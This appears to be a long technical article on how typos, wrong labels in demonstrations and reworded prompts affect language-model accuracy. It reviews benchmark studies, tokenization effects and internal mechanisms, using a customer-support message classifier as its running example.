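For wrong labels in demonstrations, researchers can control the dose by changing how many of the k labels are correct. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) measures accuracy y at several values of s, the percentage of correct labels, and fits a straight line:

y = β₀ + β₁ · s

The slope β₁ is the sensitivity to labels. A slope of 0.3, which is close to the average in that study, means that accuracy falls by 0.3 points for every percentage point of labels that turn wrong. Suppose the support desk's sorter reaches 84% accuracy with all labels correct, 78% with half of them correct and 60% with none. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.24. If one label in eight is wrong, s falls by 12.5 points, and the line predicts that accuracy falls by 3 points. But getting half the labels wrong lowers accuracy by only 6 points, which suggests a loss nearer 1.5 points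 for one in eight. A straight line can therefore overstate the harm at the error rates a real store is likely to have.

The study's other measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio, compares the harm from random labels with the benefit of having demonstrations at all:

ratio = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − zero-shot accuracy)

If a model scores 80% with correct labels, 74% with random labels and 60% with a zero-shot prompt, the ratio is 6/20, or 0.3. This means random labels removed 30% of the gain from the demonstrations. The researchers cut off values below 0 and above 1.

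The formula works poorly when demonstrations improve accuracy little or not at all. If a model scores 72% zero-shot, 70% with correct labels and 66% with random ones, the ratio is 4/(−2) = −2. The cut-off changes this to 0, as if labels had no effect, although random labels lowered accuracy by 4 points. If the zero-shot score were 69%, the ratio would be 4/1, which the cut-off would change to 1. This problem is likely with models that already do the task well without demonstrations, so the ratio is best reported with all three accuracies.

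The share of random labels that are wrong also depends on the number of possible labels. With two labels, half are right by chance, but with the support desk's six categories only a sixth are. At the same slope of 0.3, random labels would lower accuracy by 15 points in the two-label task and 25 at the support desk.

### PromptRobust and comparisons across tasks

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues introduced PromptRobust, a benchmark that used the relative drop in performance, which they called the performance drop rate, to compare results across 13 datasets with different scoring rules. The main attacks changed only the instruction, not the sample (the text to classify). Because one bad instruction can spoil the answers to every sample, they searched for the changes that lowered performance most over a whole dataset, which took about 100 passes through the data for each adversarial instruction.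 A smaller test combined adversarial instructions with samples that other researchers had already altered to mislead models. This usually lowered performance further but sometimes raised it.

The average relative drop ranged from 8% for GPT-4 and UL2, an older Google model, to 69% for Vicuna, an open model from 2023. GPT-4's figure understates its sensitivity because running the search on it was too expensive. Zhu and colleagues instead gave it the instructions that had worked against ChatGPT, and such instructions were generally much less effective on another model. *Brittlebench* has since tested much newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Typos and similar word-level changes still lowered accuracy by several points, even in the largest models, but these are absolute drops and not comparable with PromptRobust's relative ones.

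Dividing by the clean score does not make tasks comparable if their chance levels differ. A fall from 60% to 55% is a relative drop of 8.3% whatever the number of labels. With two equally common labels, however, guessing already gives 50%, and the model has lost half of its advantage over guessing. With six, guessing gives 16.7%, and the loss is only 11.5% of the advantage:

drop above chance = (A − A′) / (A − chance level)

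Clean accuracy also distorts the comparison. A two-point drop is a relative drop of 2.2% from a score of 90% but 10% from a score of 20%, and near zero the relative drop becomes meaningless. Zhu and colleagues took word replacements that had worked against T5, an older Google model, and tried them on Vicuna, where the average relative drop was −139%. Taken literally, the attack more than doubled the score, presumably because some clean scores were tiny. Absolute measures can hide sensitivity when the clean score is low. GPT-4.1 appeared stable on Humanity's Last Exam in the pseudo-word experiment, but its clean score was only 3.8%, so it could not fall far. When accuracy is high, a small absolute drop can matter a good deal. In the shop's test, accuracy fell by 2 points, but misfiled messages rose from 100 to 120, which is 20% more work for whoever has to reroute them.

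The scoring rule can create sensitivity that has little to do with understanding. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 differently worded prompts. They attribute much of the measured sensitivity to scoring by label probabilities and to rigid matching, which marks a correct answer as wrong if its wording differs from the reference answer. Whether this sensitivity is an artefact depends on the system, because if a support desk routes messages by the model's exact wording, a correct answer in the wrong words still misroutes the message.

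Altering a text sometimes changes its right answer. Zhu and colleagues had five volunteers compare 100 altered instructions with the originals, and the volunteers accepted at least 85% as equivalent. They rejected an instruction to "pause between 'positive' and 'negative'" instead of choosing between them, but accepted one to resolve a mathematical "answer" instead of a "question". The researchers reached similar conclusions when they repeated their analysis without the rejected instructions.

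When the drop in accuracy is small, a few items whose meaning was changed by a typo can decide the test's result. Suppose the typo had changed the meaning of 10 of the shop's 50 newly misfiled messages, as when "not" becomes "now". Without those 10 messages, there are 40 losses and 30 gains. The drop shrinks to 1 point and χ² falls from 5.0 to 1.4, which is too low to count as evidence that typos lower the sorter's accuracy.

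## What a misspelt word does inside the model

For many language models, "young" is a single token. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "youneg", where a stray "e" splits the word into two tokens, "you" and "neg". Neither token relates to age, and "you" is a common word with its own meaning. The model's layers then have to recover "young" from these tokens and the surrounding text.

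### Why one letter changes several tokens

Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Broken Tokens?* The tokenizer's vocabulary starts with single bytes (an English letter is one byte) and grows by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces. To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. A frequent word becomes a single piece because the vocabulary contains every merge needed to build it. A wrong letter blocks some of those merges and allows others, so the pieces can change on both sides of the error.

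Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how errors change the tokens produced by five families of tokenizers. With errors in 10% of the text, replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word changed 1.0 to 1.7. By this count, a typo changes the input more than a missing word does, even though deleting a word usually removes more meaning.

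Tokenizers also split correctly spelt words into pieces. According to *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), the tokenizer of Llama 2 7B splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four. A model therefore has to assemble words from odd pieces even when they are spelt correctly.

### How the layers rebuild a word

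Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, each with two main parts. Attention carries information from one position in the text to another. A feed-forward network, or MLP, then transforms the activation at each position separately.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced how these parts join two pieces into a word. They split words that are normally one token and compared the late-layer activation at the last piece with the one for the whole word. The two were almost identical for some splits but not for others. They then copied single activations from a split that matched into one that didn't, to see which activations carried the word.

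Most of the processing happened in the second layer, where attention passed a signal from the word's first piece to its last, and the MLP combined that signal with the last piece. Copying the attention output closed 53% of the gap between failure and success when two words differed only in their first piece, and copying the MLP output closed the same share when they differed only in their last piece. The same two stages appeared in all twelve models tested, although some models spread them over as many as ten layers.

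A model can fail to combine a word's tokens even when the word is spelled correctly. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 7B treated it much like the whole word, and "technology" was among the likely continuations. When the split was "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), 23% of words with several tokens could never be decoded from the activation at their last token, though the model may have represented their meaning in some other form.

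In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made every character a separate token. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, they could still recover 96.8% of the original tokens from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and the model's accuracy fell by only 3.5 points. Erasing these rebuilt words from the early layers onwards lowered accuracy substantially, so the model was using them. Blocking attention between the letters of a word in the early layers also reduced performance.

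However, the share of words recovered does not predict accuracy across model families. Llama 3.2 3B recovered 69.9% of the tokens but lost 35.8 points of accuracy, while Qwen 2.5 7B recovered 53.8% and lost 2.3. This may be partly because Llama recovered most of its words only in later layers, where erasing them no longer made much difference to its answers.

### Neurons and attention heads that respond to typos

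In all these experiments the letters were correct, so the right word could always be assembled from them. Tsuji and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that respond to wrong letters. They tested ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model received a dictionary definition, such as "a young swan", and had to name the word, in this case "cygnet".

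For each model, the researchers kept only definitions that it answered correctly and with high confidence. This left 5,000 for Gemma and Qwen, and 1,000 for Llama. They then inserted a random letter or digit into each of 1 to 16 of the tokens that mattered most for the answer. Because of the selection, accuracy started at 100% and typos could only lower it. It fell as typos accumulated, but less in larger models. Targeting the most important tokens makes the losses larger than accidental typos would, while using only high-confidence definitions makes them smaller.

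A typo also changes the number of tokens, so the researchers needed a control for that. For "a / you / neg / swan" they used "a / y / oung / swan", which has the same number of tokens but no misspelling. With s for a neuron's average activation (a neuron here is one unit inside an MLP), its typo score is:

Δ = s(typo) − max[s(clean), s(split)]

Tsuji and colleagues called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores "typo neurons" and switched them off by setting their output to zero. The table gives accuracy in percent. With all neurons on and no typo, every model scores 100.

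| Model | One typo, all neurons on | No typo, typo neurons off | One typo, typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86 | 84 | 73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93 | 93 | 90 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95 | 96 | 91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69 | 73 | 46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90 | 87 | 79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94 | 83 | 80 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 92 | 84 | 71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92 | 86 | 80 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 95 | 92 | 82 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 96 | 93 | 85 |

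Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered scores by at most 3 points, except in Llama 3.2 1B, so the typo neurons matter. They also matter for correctly spelt text. In six of the ten models, switching them off lowered scores more on clean definitions than on misspelt ones. Only three of the Qwen models showed the opposite pattern. The researchers suggest that these neurons also process grammar and word forms.

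The positions of the typo neurons only partly fit the account of word assembly. Gemma 2 had many in its early layers, where the model assembles pieces into words, but Llama and Qwen had many in their late layers. All the models also had many in the middle layers, where the researchers think context helps identify the intended word. In Gemma 2, more typo neurons in the early middle layers were active when the model answered correctly despite the typo. But a neuron can also score highly because the typo disrupts it, and the method cannot distinguish such neurons from those that help repair the word.

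The evidence that some attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) specialise in handling typos is weaker. The heads that responded most to typos spread their attention more widely over the text, which would make sense if they were gathering context. But when the 1.5% of heads that responded most to typos were switched off in Gemma 2 27B, the model still had 69% accuracy on definitions without typos, compared with 35% when as many random heads were switched off. In Qwen 2.5 3B, switching off the typo heads did far more harm than switching off random ones, but the harm was about the same with and without a typo. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and a small random set of heads may happen to include an essential one.

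### Broken tokens or wrong letters

If typos hurt performance mainly because they break up tokens, breaking up correctly spelt words should hurt it about as much. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) gave models GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school maths word problems, with every character as its own token.

| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens (%) | Accuracy with single characters (%) | Relative drop (%) |
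|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6 | 93.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 86.8 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3 | 58.6 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9 | 24.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8 | 69.6 | 15.9 |

Broken tokens alone barely reduce the larger models' performance, even when every word is split. The models did not comment on the odd input or rewrite it in their reasoning, so they must have repaired it inside their layers.

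Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern on 20 benchmarks. When they split the text at random into smaller valid tokens, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance on average, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. All three models kept more when they wrote a free answer than when they had to pick an option. GSM8K may therefore understate the loss in performance for a support desk that asks the model only for a category. English may also be a favourable case, since *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that robustness varies between languages.

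All these models had been instruction-tuned. Base models given single-character tokens wrote strings such as "I aam glade tio hear". They could still recognise the words, since the base version of Llama 3.1 8B could repeat a broken-up word correctly 90.8% of the time, almost as often as the tuned version. But neither version could reliably tell a correctly spelt word in unusual tokens from a real misspelling. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a base model continues the text in the same apparently misspelt style, while a tuned model treats the request and its reply as separate turns and writes the reply normally.

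A rough comparison on MMLU suggests that wrong letters matter more than broken tokens. Random splitting throughout the text lowered the tuned Llama 3.1 8B's score by 11.6 points. In Suresh and colleagues' experiment, typos in just 5% of the words lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 15.7 points, although they must have broken far fewer tokens. The two teams set up the benchmark differently, so the drops can't be compared precisely, but broken tokens can hardly account for most of the loss from typos.

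Extra characters can also make text harder for a model to use, even when no information is lost. Zhuo and colleagues also scattered meaningless characters through the GSM8K problems without removing any letters. Qwen3-30B, with its thinking mode off, scored 94.1% on the normal text and 91.4% with single-character tokens, but only 43.4% on the noisy text. The noisy text still contained everything needed to solve the problems, so the difficulty lay in separating it from the added characters. An ordinary typo can create the same difficulty on a small scale. "Youneg" contains all five letters of "young", but the stray "e" produces two tokens that suggest other meanings.

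Tao and colleagues make the strongest case that tokenization explains how typos affect models. Embedding models that shared a tokenizer responded more similarly to character errors, though such models are often closely related in other ways. Tokenization does not explain all of their results, because a word edit moved the embedding about three times as far as a character edit that changed the same number of tokens.

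### Rewriting the text first

A model can also repair the text in its reply, by writing a clean version before it answers. On the noisy GSM8K problems, Qwen3-30B with thinking turned off did this unprompted in about two thirds of its replies, but most of its rewrites contained errors. Telling it to remove the noise raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and one worked example raised it to 78.8%. Llama 3.1 70B rarely rewrote a problem unprompted, and the worked example raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 50.8%.

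A rewrite helps only if it is correct. Without special instructions, Qwen3-30B solved 93% of the problems it restored correctly, 28% of those it restored with errors and 33% of those it did not rewrite at all. Some of that gap probably arose because the easier texts were also easier to restore. But the prompts did change outcomes. With the worked example, about 15% of all problems went from a wrong answer without a rewrite to a right answer with a correct rewrite.

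Qwen3-30B wrote its clean versions in whole words, even when the worked example was spelt out in single-character tokens. Zhuo and colleagues infer that the model had recovered much of the meaning before it began to write, and was not copying letters one by one.

The support desk could use the same method by asking the model to correct the message before giving the category. That would make every reply longer. The result on very noisy text also doesn't show how much the method would help with three typos in thirty words. The correction couldn't improve the search, because the software retrieves the eight past messages before the model writes anything.

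### Models that read characters or bytes

Another remedy is to give the model smaller units from the start. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, found that tokenizers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to noise, because one wrong letter breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. In *KOMBO* (2026), the performance of Korean models that read characters or parts of characters declined gradually as the typo rate rose to 40%, while models with larger units were highly vulnerable to typos.

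Tao and colleagues trained four small embedding models with the same method. One, CANINE, reads single characters, so a typo cannot break its tokens. They then replaced 10% of the characters in a sentence similarity test at random. This is heavy damage, since about 41% of five-letter words contain an error at that rate (1 − 0.9⁵). CANINE kept 70% of its clean score, and the other three kept 53% on average. If this gap is due only to the units the models read, reading characters avoided roughly a third of the loss. The remaining two thirds presumably came from the wrong letters themselves.

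*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) tested a compromise that keeps the ordinary tokenizer but builds each token's embedding from its bytes, so that tokens with similar spelling start with similar embeddings. On 110 pairs of clean and misspelt prompts, a model with 124 million parameters was more robust with these embeddings than with ordinary ones on every overall measure. Both versions still failed on some severe typos when the model did not know the relevant fact.

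The advantage of smaller units also appears in a much larger model. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni et al., 2024) tested a byte-level model with 8 billion parameters on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. The text contained added character-level noise, including randomly dropped and repeated characters. The byte-level model scored several points higher than a token-based Llama 3 model trained on comparable data.

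## How much typos lower performance, by task and model

The complaint about the double charge has three typos in thirty words, a typo rate of 10%. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put typos into MMLU questions at that rate, and GPT-5.2 lost 0.8 points. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that keyboard errors lowered the newer GPT-5.4's scores by an average of 9.3 points on four other benchmarks. The smaller loss fits the view that capable models tolerate ordinary typos, while the larger one looks more like a general weakness. Both views have good evidence, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in typo rate, task and scoring.

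### How often people mistype

Researchers often test typo rates of 40% or even 70%, which would mean 12 or 21 typos in the complaint. It is hard to check whether anyone writes like that, because no typo rate for messages to deployed chatbots seems to be public. The available figures are indirect. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2004 reporting that roughly 14% of health search queries contain typos. If those queries averaged three words, that would be about 5 typos per 100 words, twice the rate in the school essays mentioned earlier. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) found that people made about twice as many spelling errors as AI agents in live chats, but a per-word rate for either group can't be worked out from that ratio.

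A typo rate of 10% is therefore probably high for ordinary typing, though a customer in a hurry could reach it. Results at 40% and 70% show how models cope with badly damaged text.

### Typos that follow the keyboard

The broadest evidence for a general weakness comes from *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, the 2026 study that introduced MulTypo. For a text of n words and a typo rate τ, MulTypo inserts τ · n typos, rounded to a whole number. It picks each word with a probability proportional to the square root of its length:

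P(wᵢ) = √|wᵢ| / Σ √|wⱼ|, summed over all words j in the text

MulTypo is 1.5 times as likely to put a typo in a nine-letter word as in a four-letter one, because people make more typos in longer words. It is also more likely to place the typo later in the word. It replaces a letter with a neighbouring key, adds a letter, drops one, or swaps two adjacent letters typed with different hands. After each typo, it halves that word's weight in the next random selection. It does not alter numbers, including words such as "three", because changing them could change the right answer.

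To check that the typos looked human, the researchers had at least 15 people per language judge 30 sentences. Half had typos from MulTypo, and half from a simpler generator that ignored the keyboard. English readers considered 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural on average, compared with 4.8 of the other 15. The results table covers 12 languages, although the text describes tests in only seven. MulTypo did significantly better in all of them except Arabic.

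The main experiment tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters: base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, each in three sizes. The prompts usually contained three demonstrations, and typos were added to the test items but not the task instructions. Scores fell in every model family and on every kind of task. At a typo rate of 10%, the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models dropped from just over 50 to about 45 on reading comprehension. They lost almost nothing at that rate on natural language inference, which involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In mathematics, they dropped from about 40 to 27 at a typo rate of 70%.

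The researchers conclude that typos harm reasoning more than simple classification, which would favor the support desk because it only needs a category. But raw scores on the two kinds of task are hard to compare, because guessing earns a third of the marks on inference and almost none in free-form mathematics. The table therefore lists the drop above chance alongside the study's scores for the tuned Gemma 3 4B, averaged over up to four languages.

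| Task | Score at 10% typos | Score at 40% | Score at 70% | Relative drop from 10% to 70% | Drop above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (XNLI) | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 23% | 56% |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 19% | 29% |
| Exam questions (MMMLU) | 43.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 28% | 66% |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | 28% | 28% |
| Translation (FLORES-200) | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 | 16% | 16% |

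Performance above chance falls about twice as much on inference as on mathematics. The ranking of tasks therefore depends on whether scores are corrected for chance, at least for this small model at high typo rates. The Qwen models' stable inference scores at a 10% typo rate are better evidence that ordinary typos do little harm to classification, because their loss was close to zero and would stay small after the correction.

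A harder mathematics test gave similar results. On 60 problems per language from AIME, an American school competition, the Qwen3 models generally lost accuracy as typos increased, and the larger ones were more stable. Up to three demonstrations raised the scores of Gemma and Qwen but barely changed the gap between clean and misspelt input. The eight past messages in the support desk's prompt may therefore improve its accuracy without making it less sensitive to typos.

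The instruction-tuned Gemma models scored higher than the base models, but their mathematics scores also fell, from about 48 to 33 at a typo rate of 40%.

### Which typos and which language

The source of the typos makes a large difference to scores at high typo rates. The MulTypo researchers also tested Gemma 3 4B on real misspellings that Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues had extracted from Wikipedia. At a typo rate of 70%, the model scored 38.8 in mathematics with MulTypo's errors, 16.4 with the Wikipedia errors and 12.0 with the simpler generator's errors. At 10%, the scores were 53.8, 53.3 and 46.9.

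MulTypo's typos were the mildest of the three kinds in 12 of the 15 comparisons in the study's table, although the study describes them as generally falling between the other two in severity. Some of the Wikipedia edits replaced a word with one of a different meaning rather than just misspelling it. MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged, which may also have kept its mathematics scores high. A study that uses MulTypo could therefore underestimate the harm from messier real errors, though the difference was small for most tasks at 10%.

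The effect of typos also varies by language. At a typo rate of 10%, Qwen's average score fell by 17.5% in Bengali but 3.3% in French, while Gemma's fell by 11.9% in Russian and rose by 2.0% in English. The researchers describe English as consistently among the most robust languages, but Qwen's score fell by 5.6% in English, more than in four of the other seven languages tested. In translation, typos hurt Gemma less when it translated from English than into English. English-only tests may underestimate the effect of typos for a shop whose customers write in Hindi or Bengali.

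### Whether larger models are more robust

The MulTypo study states in its introduction that size does not guarantee robustness, but its later discussion describes larger models as more robust. The table gives the relative drop in performance at a typo rate of 10%, averaged over tasks and languages, with the loss in points in brackets.

| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
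| Gemma 3 | 9.9% (2.4) | 5.7% (2.9) | 3.7% (2.3) |
| OLMo 2 | 9.5% (1.7) | 7.9% (2.5) | 4.3% (1.7) |
| Qwen3 | 5.7% (1.7) | 8.2% (4.0) | 5.7% (2.9) |

In Gemma and OLMo, the relative drop shrinks steadily with size, but the smallest and largest models lose nearly the same number of points. The larger models lose a smaller share mainly because they start from a higher score. In Qwen, the largest model does no better than the smallest even in relative terms. The warning is correct that every model loses some performance, but it seems to rule out any benefit from size, and in two of the three families larger models do lose a smaller share of their score.

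The same problem affects a much larger comparison, *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 models, from Gemma 3 270M to Qwen3 235B and GPT-5 mini. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B reword benchmark items with synonyms or rearrange the sentences, for instance from active to passive, but they did not test typos. Synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.72 points, and rearrangement by 1.64. Synonyms had a smaller effect on SQuAD, where the model finds the answer in a passage (3.38 points), and on AMEGA, a test of clinical advice (1.25 points out of 50).

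Larger models lost more points on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. Kostić and colleagues infer that size can make models more fragile. However, MMLU has four options, so guessing earns 25%, and some of the small models started so close to that score that they had little room to fall. Llama 3.2 1B started at 25.7% and lost 0.9 points. Among models that started well above chance, larger models lost a smaller share of their advantage over guessing. Qwen3 235B lost 9.4 points, or 16% of its advantage, while Llama 3.2 3B lost 7.0 points, or 21%. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models lost fewer points.

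The synonyms may also have been less harmless than intended. In the researchers' example, the answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", which removes a clue for readers who know the established term. The 7.72-point drop is therefore a poor estimate of how much ordinary rewording lowers performance, and it doesn't directly measure the effect of spelling errors.

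Size is also a weak guide to choosing between individual models. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open models on identifying what a user wanted, a task similar to the support desk's. Qwen2 7B had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, but lost nearly nine times as many points to typos as Qwen2.5 7B, a model of the same size. The exact ratio is unreliable because the test used one random set of typos on 500 messages, especially if Qwen2.5 lost only a few answers. *LANTERN* (2026) likewise found that robustness depends on both the model and the dataset. In one of its tests, the small model Phi-3.5-mini had the largest drop, 10.6%. This may be because its creators favored synthetic and filtered training text, leaving it with little exposure to messy writing.

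### Typos in second-language English

Customers who write in a second language may make typos as well as grammatical errors. Liu and colleagues tested whether the two together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. They gave models each item in four versions: standard English, simulated second-language English, standard English with typos, and second-language English with typos. Software rewrote the items in the style of beginning English learners from eight language backgrounds, including Arabic and Spanish, and MulTypo added the typos.

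With Δ for the loss relative to standard English without typos, the interaction term is:

δ = (Δ for second-language English + Δ for typos) − Δ for both together

If δ is zero, the combined loss equals the sum of the separate losses. A positive δ means the combined loss is smaller than that sum, and a negative δ means it is larger. On MMLU, beginner-level English lowered GPT-5.2's score by an average of 15.3 points, typos at a rate of 70% lowered it by 4.9, and both together lowered it by 19.7. This gives a δ of 0.5 points, so the losses are close to additive.

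The accuracy on MMLU in standard English, in percent, was:

| Model | No typos | 10% typos | 40% typos | 70% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 83.9 | 80.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 81.6 | 80.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.2 | 68.6 | 65.6 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.2 | 58.7 | 54.0 | 50.1 |

GPT-5.2 tolerated typos best, losing less than 6% of its score even with 21 typos in every thirty words. Beginner-level English lowered its score about three times as much, though simplifying an exam question that far may also remove details needed to answer it.

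The two small models have identical scores without typos, which is somewhat suspicious. Llama appears to lose 10.5 points at a typo rate of 10%, but it lost only 0.5 to 1.3 points at the same rate on the eight second-language versions. Qwen also scored 7 to 9 points higher than Llama on those versions without typos. The equal scores could be a coincidence, but a figure copied from one model to the other would explain both the equal scores and these discrepancies.

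An error in the clean score would also change the interaction term, δ, by the same amount, because δ equals the clean score minus the two scores with one disturbance, plus the score with both. Liu and colleagues report an interaction of 11.2 points for Llama and read it as saturation, meaning that once one disturbance has lowered the score, the other can lower it little further. If Llama's clean score were 59.6%, the first 10% of typos would lower the score about as much as they do in second-language English, and the interaction would be less than 2 points. In the text, they also report an interaction of 10.8 points for GPT-5.2, but the accuracies in their table give an average of about zero. The evidence for a large interaction on MMLU is therefore weak.

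The combined effect varied on the other benchmarks. On GSM8K, the combined loss was roughly the sum of the separate losses. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the combined loss was larger than that sum for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek and smaller for Qwen.

### When a typo changes the task

Typos at a rate of 70% lowered GPT-5.2's score from 0.784 to 0.529 on IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check whether a reply follows explicit instructions. The table compares the relative drops at that rate across four of Liu and colleagues' benchmarks. AlpacaFarm measures how often a judge prefers the model's reply to a reference answer.

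| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 5% | 1% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% | 6% | 10% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 14% | 12% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% (doubtful) | 13% | 17% | 33% |

GPT-5.2 loses a smaller share of its score than the other models on the first three benchmarks, but it loses as much as Llama on IFEval.

One possible reason is that some typos changed the assignment. Suppose the prompt requires a reply containing the word "refund", and a typo turns it into "refnud". The scoring rule still requires "refund", so a model fails if it copies the typo and passes if it corrects it. MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged but can alter required keywords, and Liu and colleagues kept the scoring rules fixed. At a typo rate of 70%, a keyword of average length has at least an even chance of being misspelt. A more capable model has no obvious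 advantage here, because the prompt may not indicate whether the odd spelling is deliberate.

Misspelt keywords cannot explain the whole drop, since many IFEval instructions concern length or format and contain no keyword. Heavy typos could make those instructions harder to read. Repeating the test with the keywords protected from typos would separate the two effects. Until then, the fall to 0.529 is weak evidence about how well GPT-5.2 understands misspelt text. The fall does matter for products that check replies by exact wording. If the support desk's developer misspelt "billing dispute" in the list of categories and the model copied the error, the code would reject a correct decision.

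Typos that change a question's meaning seem to account for little of the accuracy lost on ordinary questions. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) tested five open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions. Replacing letters with ones on neighbouring keys lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4.2 points, depending on the benchmark, for an average relative drop of 5.0%. Another language model judged which altered questions had kept their meaning, and on those alone the drop was 4.6%.

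### The evidence for tolerance

Joshi and colleagues found health applications notably robust, though they had expected them to be fragile. They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older medical model that does not generate text. All three classified tweets by sentiment and medical abstracts by disease, and GPT and Llama also answered questions about medical notes. The researchers added typos, replaced words with others that sound alike ("decease" for "disease"), or deleted words.

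Performance was stable or better in 151 of 270 comparisons (56%). In a separate count of 24 results with typos alone, 4 improved, 11 were stable and 9 got worse, none by more than half. Deleting words was more harmful, as none of the 24 results improved and 4 fell by more than half.

Typos can raise a model's score, as they did for one abstract about gallbladder cancer. The reference label was "digestive system disease", but the model chose "neoplasm", the category for tumours. When a typo appeared in the word "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model switched to the reference label. Its original answer was arguably reasonable, so the gain reflects ambiguous labels more than any benefit of typos.

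Joshi and colleagues call a result stable if it falls by less than 5% of its original value. By that rule, the largest Gemma and OLMo models in the MulTypo experiment would be stable at a typo rate of 10%, and so would GPT-5.2 on MMLU at 40%. The MulTypo researchers call losses of that size degradation, so the two studies differ here in how they describe small losses, but their measurements are compatible.

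Joshi and colleagues' typo rates are harder to compare. In one place they define the 10, 30 and 50% levels as shares of all characters, but elsewhere they describe choosing a share of the words and altering 20 to 50% of the letters in each. A five-letter word with two or more wrong letters is much harder to recognise than one with a single wrong letter.

Models can also tolerate errors in the instruction itself. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* changed only the request to translate and left the source text intact. The changes simulated spelling errors, phonetic guesses such as "tranzlate thees", simple phrasing and casual wording. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 500 passages for each of three language pairs.

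Spelling errors affected translation quality more consistently than simple phrasing did. The correlation between quality and similarity to the original prompt was 0.49 for ordinary spelling errors, 0.75 for phonetic ones and 0.18 for simple phrasing. These correlations measure how consistently quality fell, not how much it fell. Switching between correctly spelt prompts usually changed quality more than realistic errors did, and for one short prompt, ordinary spelling errors had no correlation with quality.

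Typos mostly damaged the form of the reply. The models added explanations, repeated the source text or wrote in the wrong language, while the translation itself often stayed much the same. GPT-4o mini was an exception because its lower scores more often reflected worse translations. Some models produced valid translations even when the request began "Reaajaky fgo trormm", presumably because the names of the two languages and the source text were still legible.

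### Results that still conflict

Typo rate and task don't explain every difference in how much performance drops. Liu and colleagues' models lost only about 3 points on HellaSwag at a typo rate of 70%. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, GPT-5.4 with reasoning lost 23 points on the same benchmark at a noise rate of 0.1. If that rate counts characters, about four in ten five-letter words contained an error, which is no more damage to the text than MulTypo does at 70%. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, but a 23-point drop is too large to attribute to chance.

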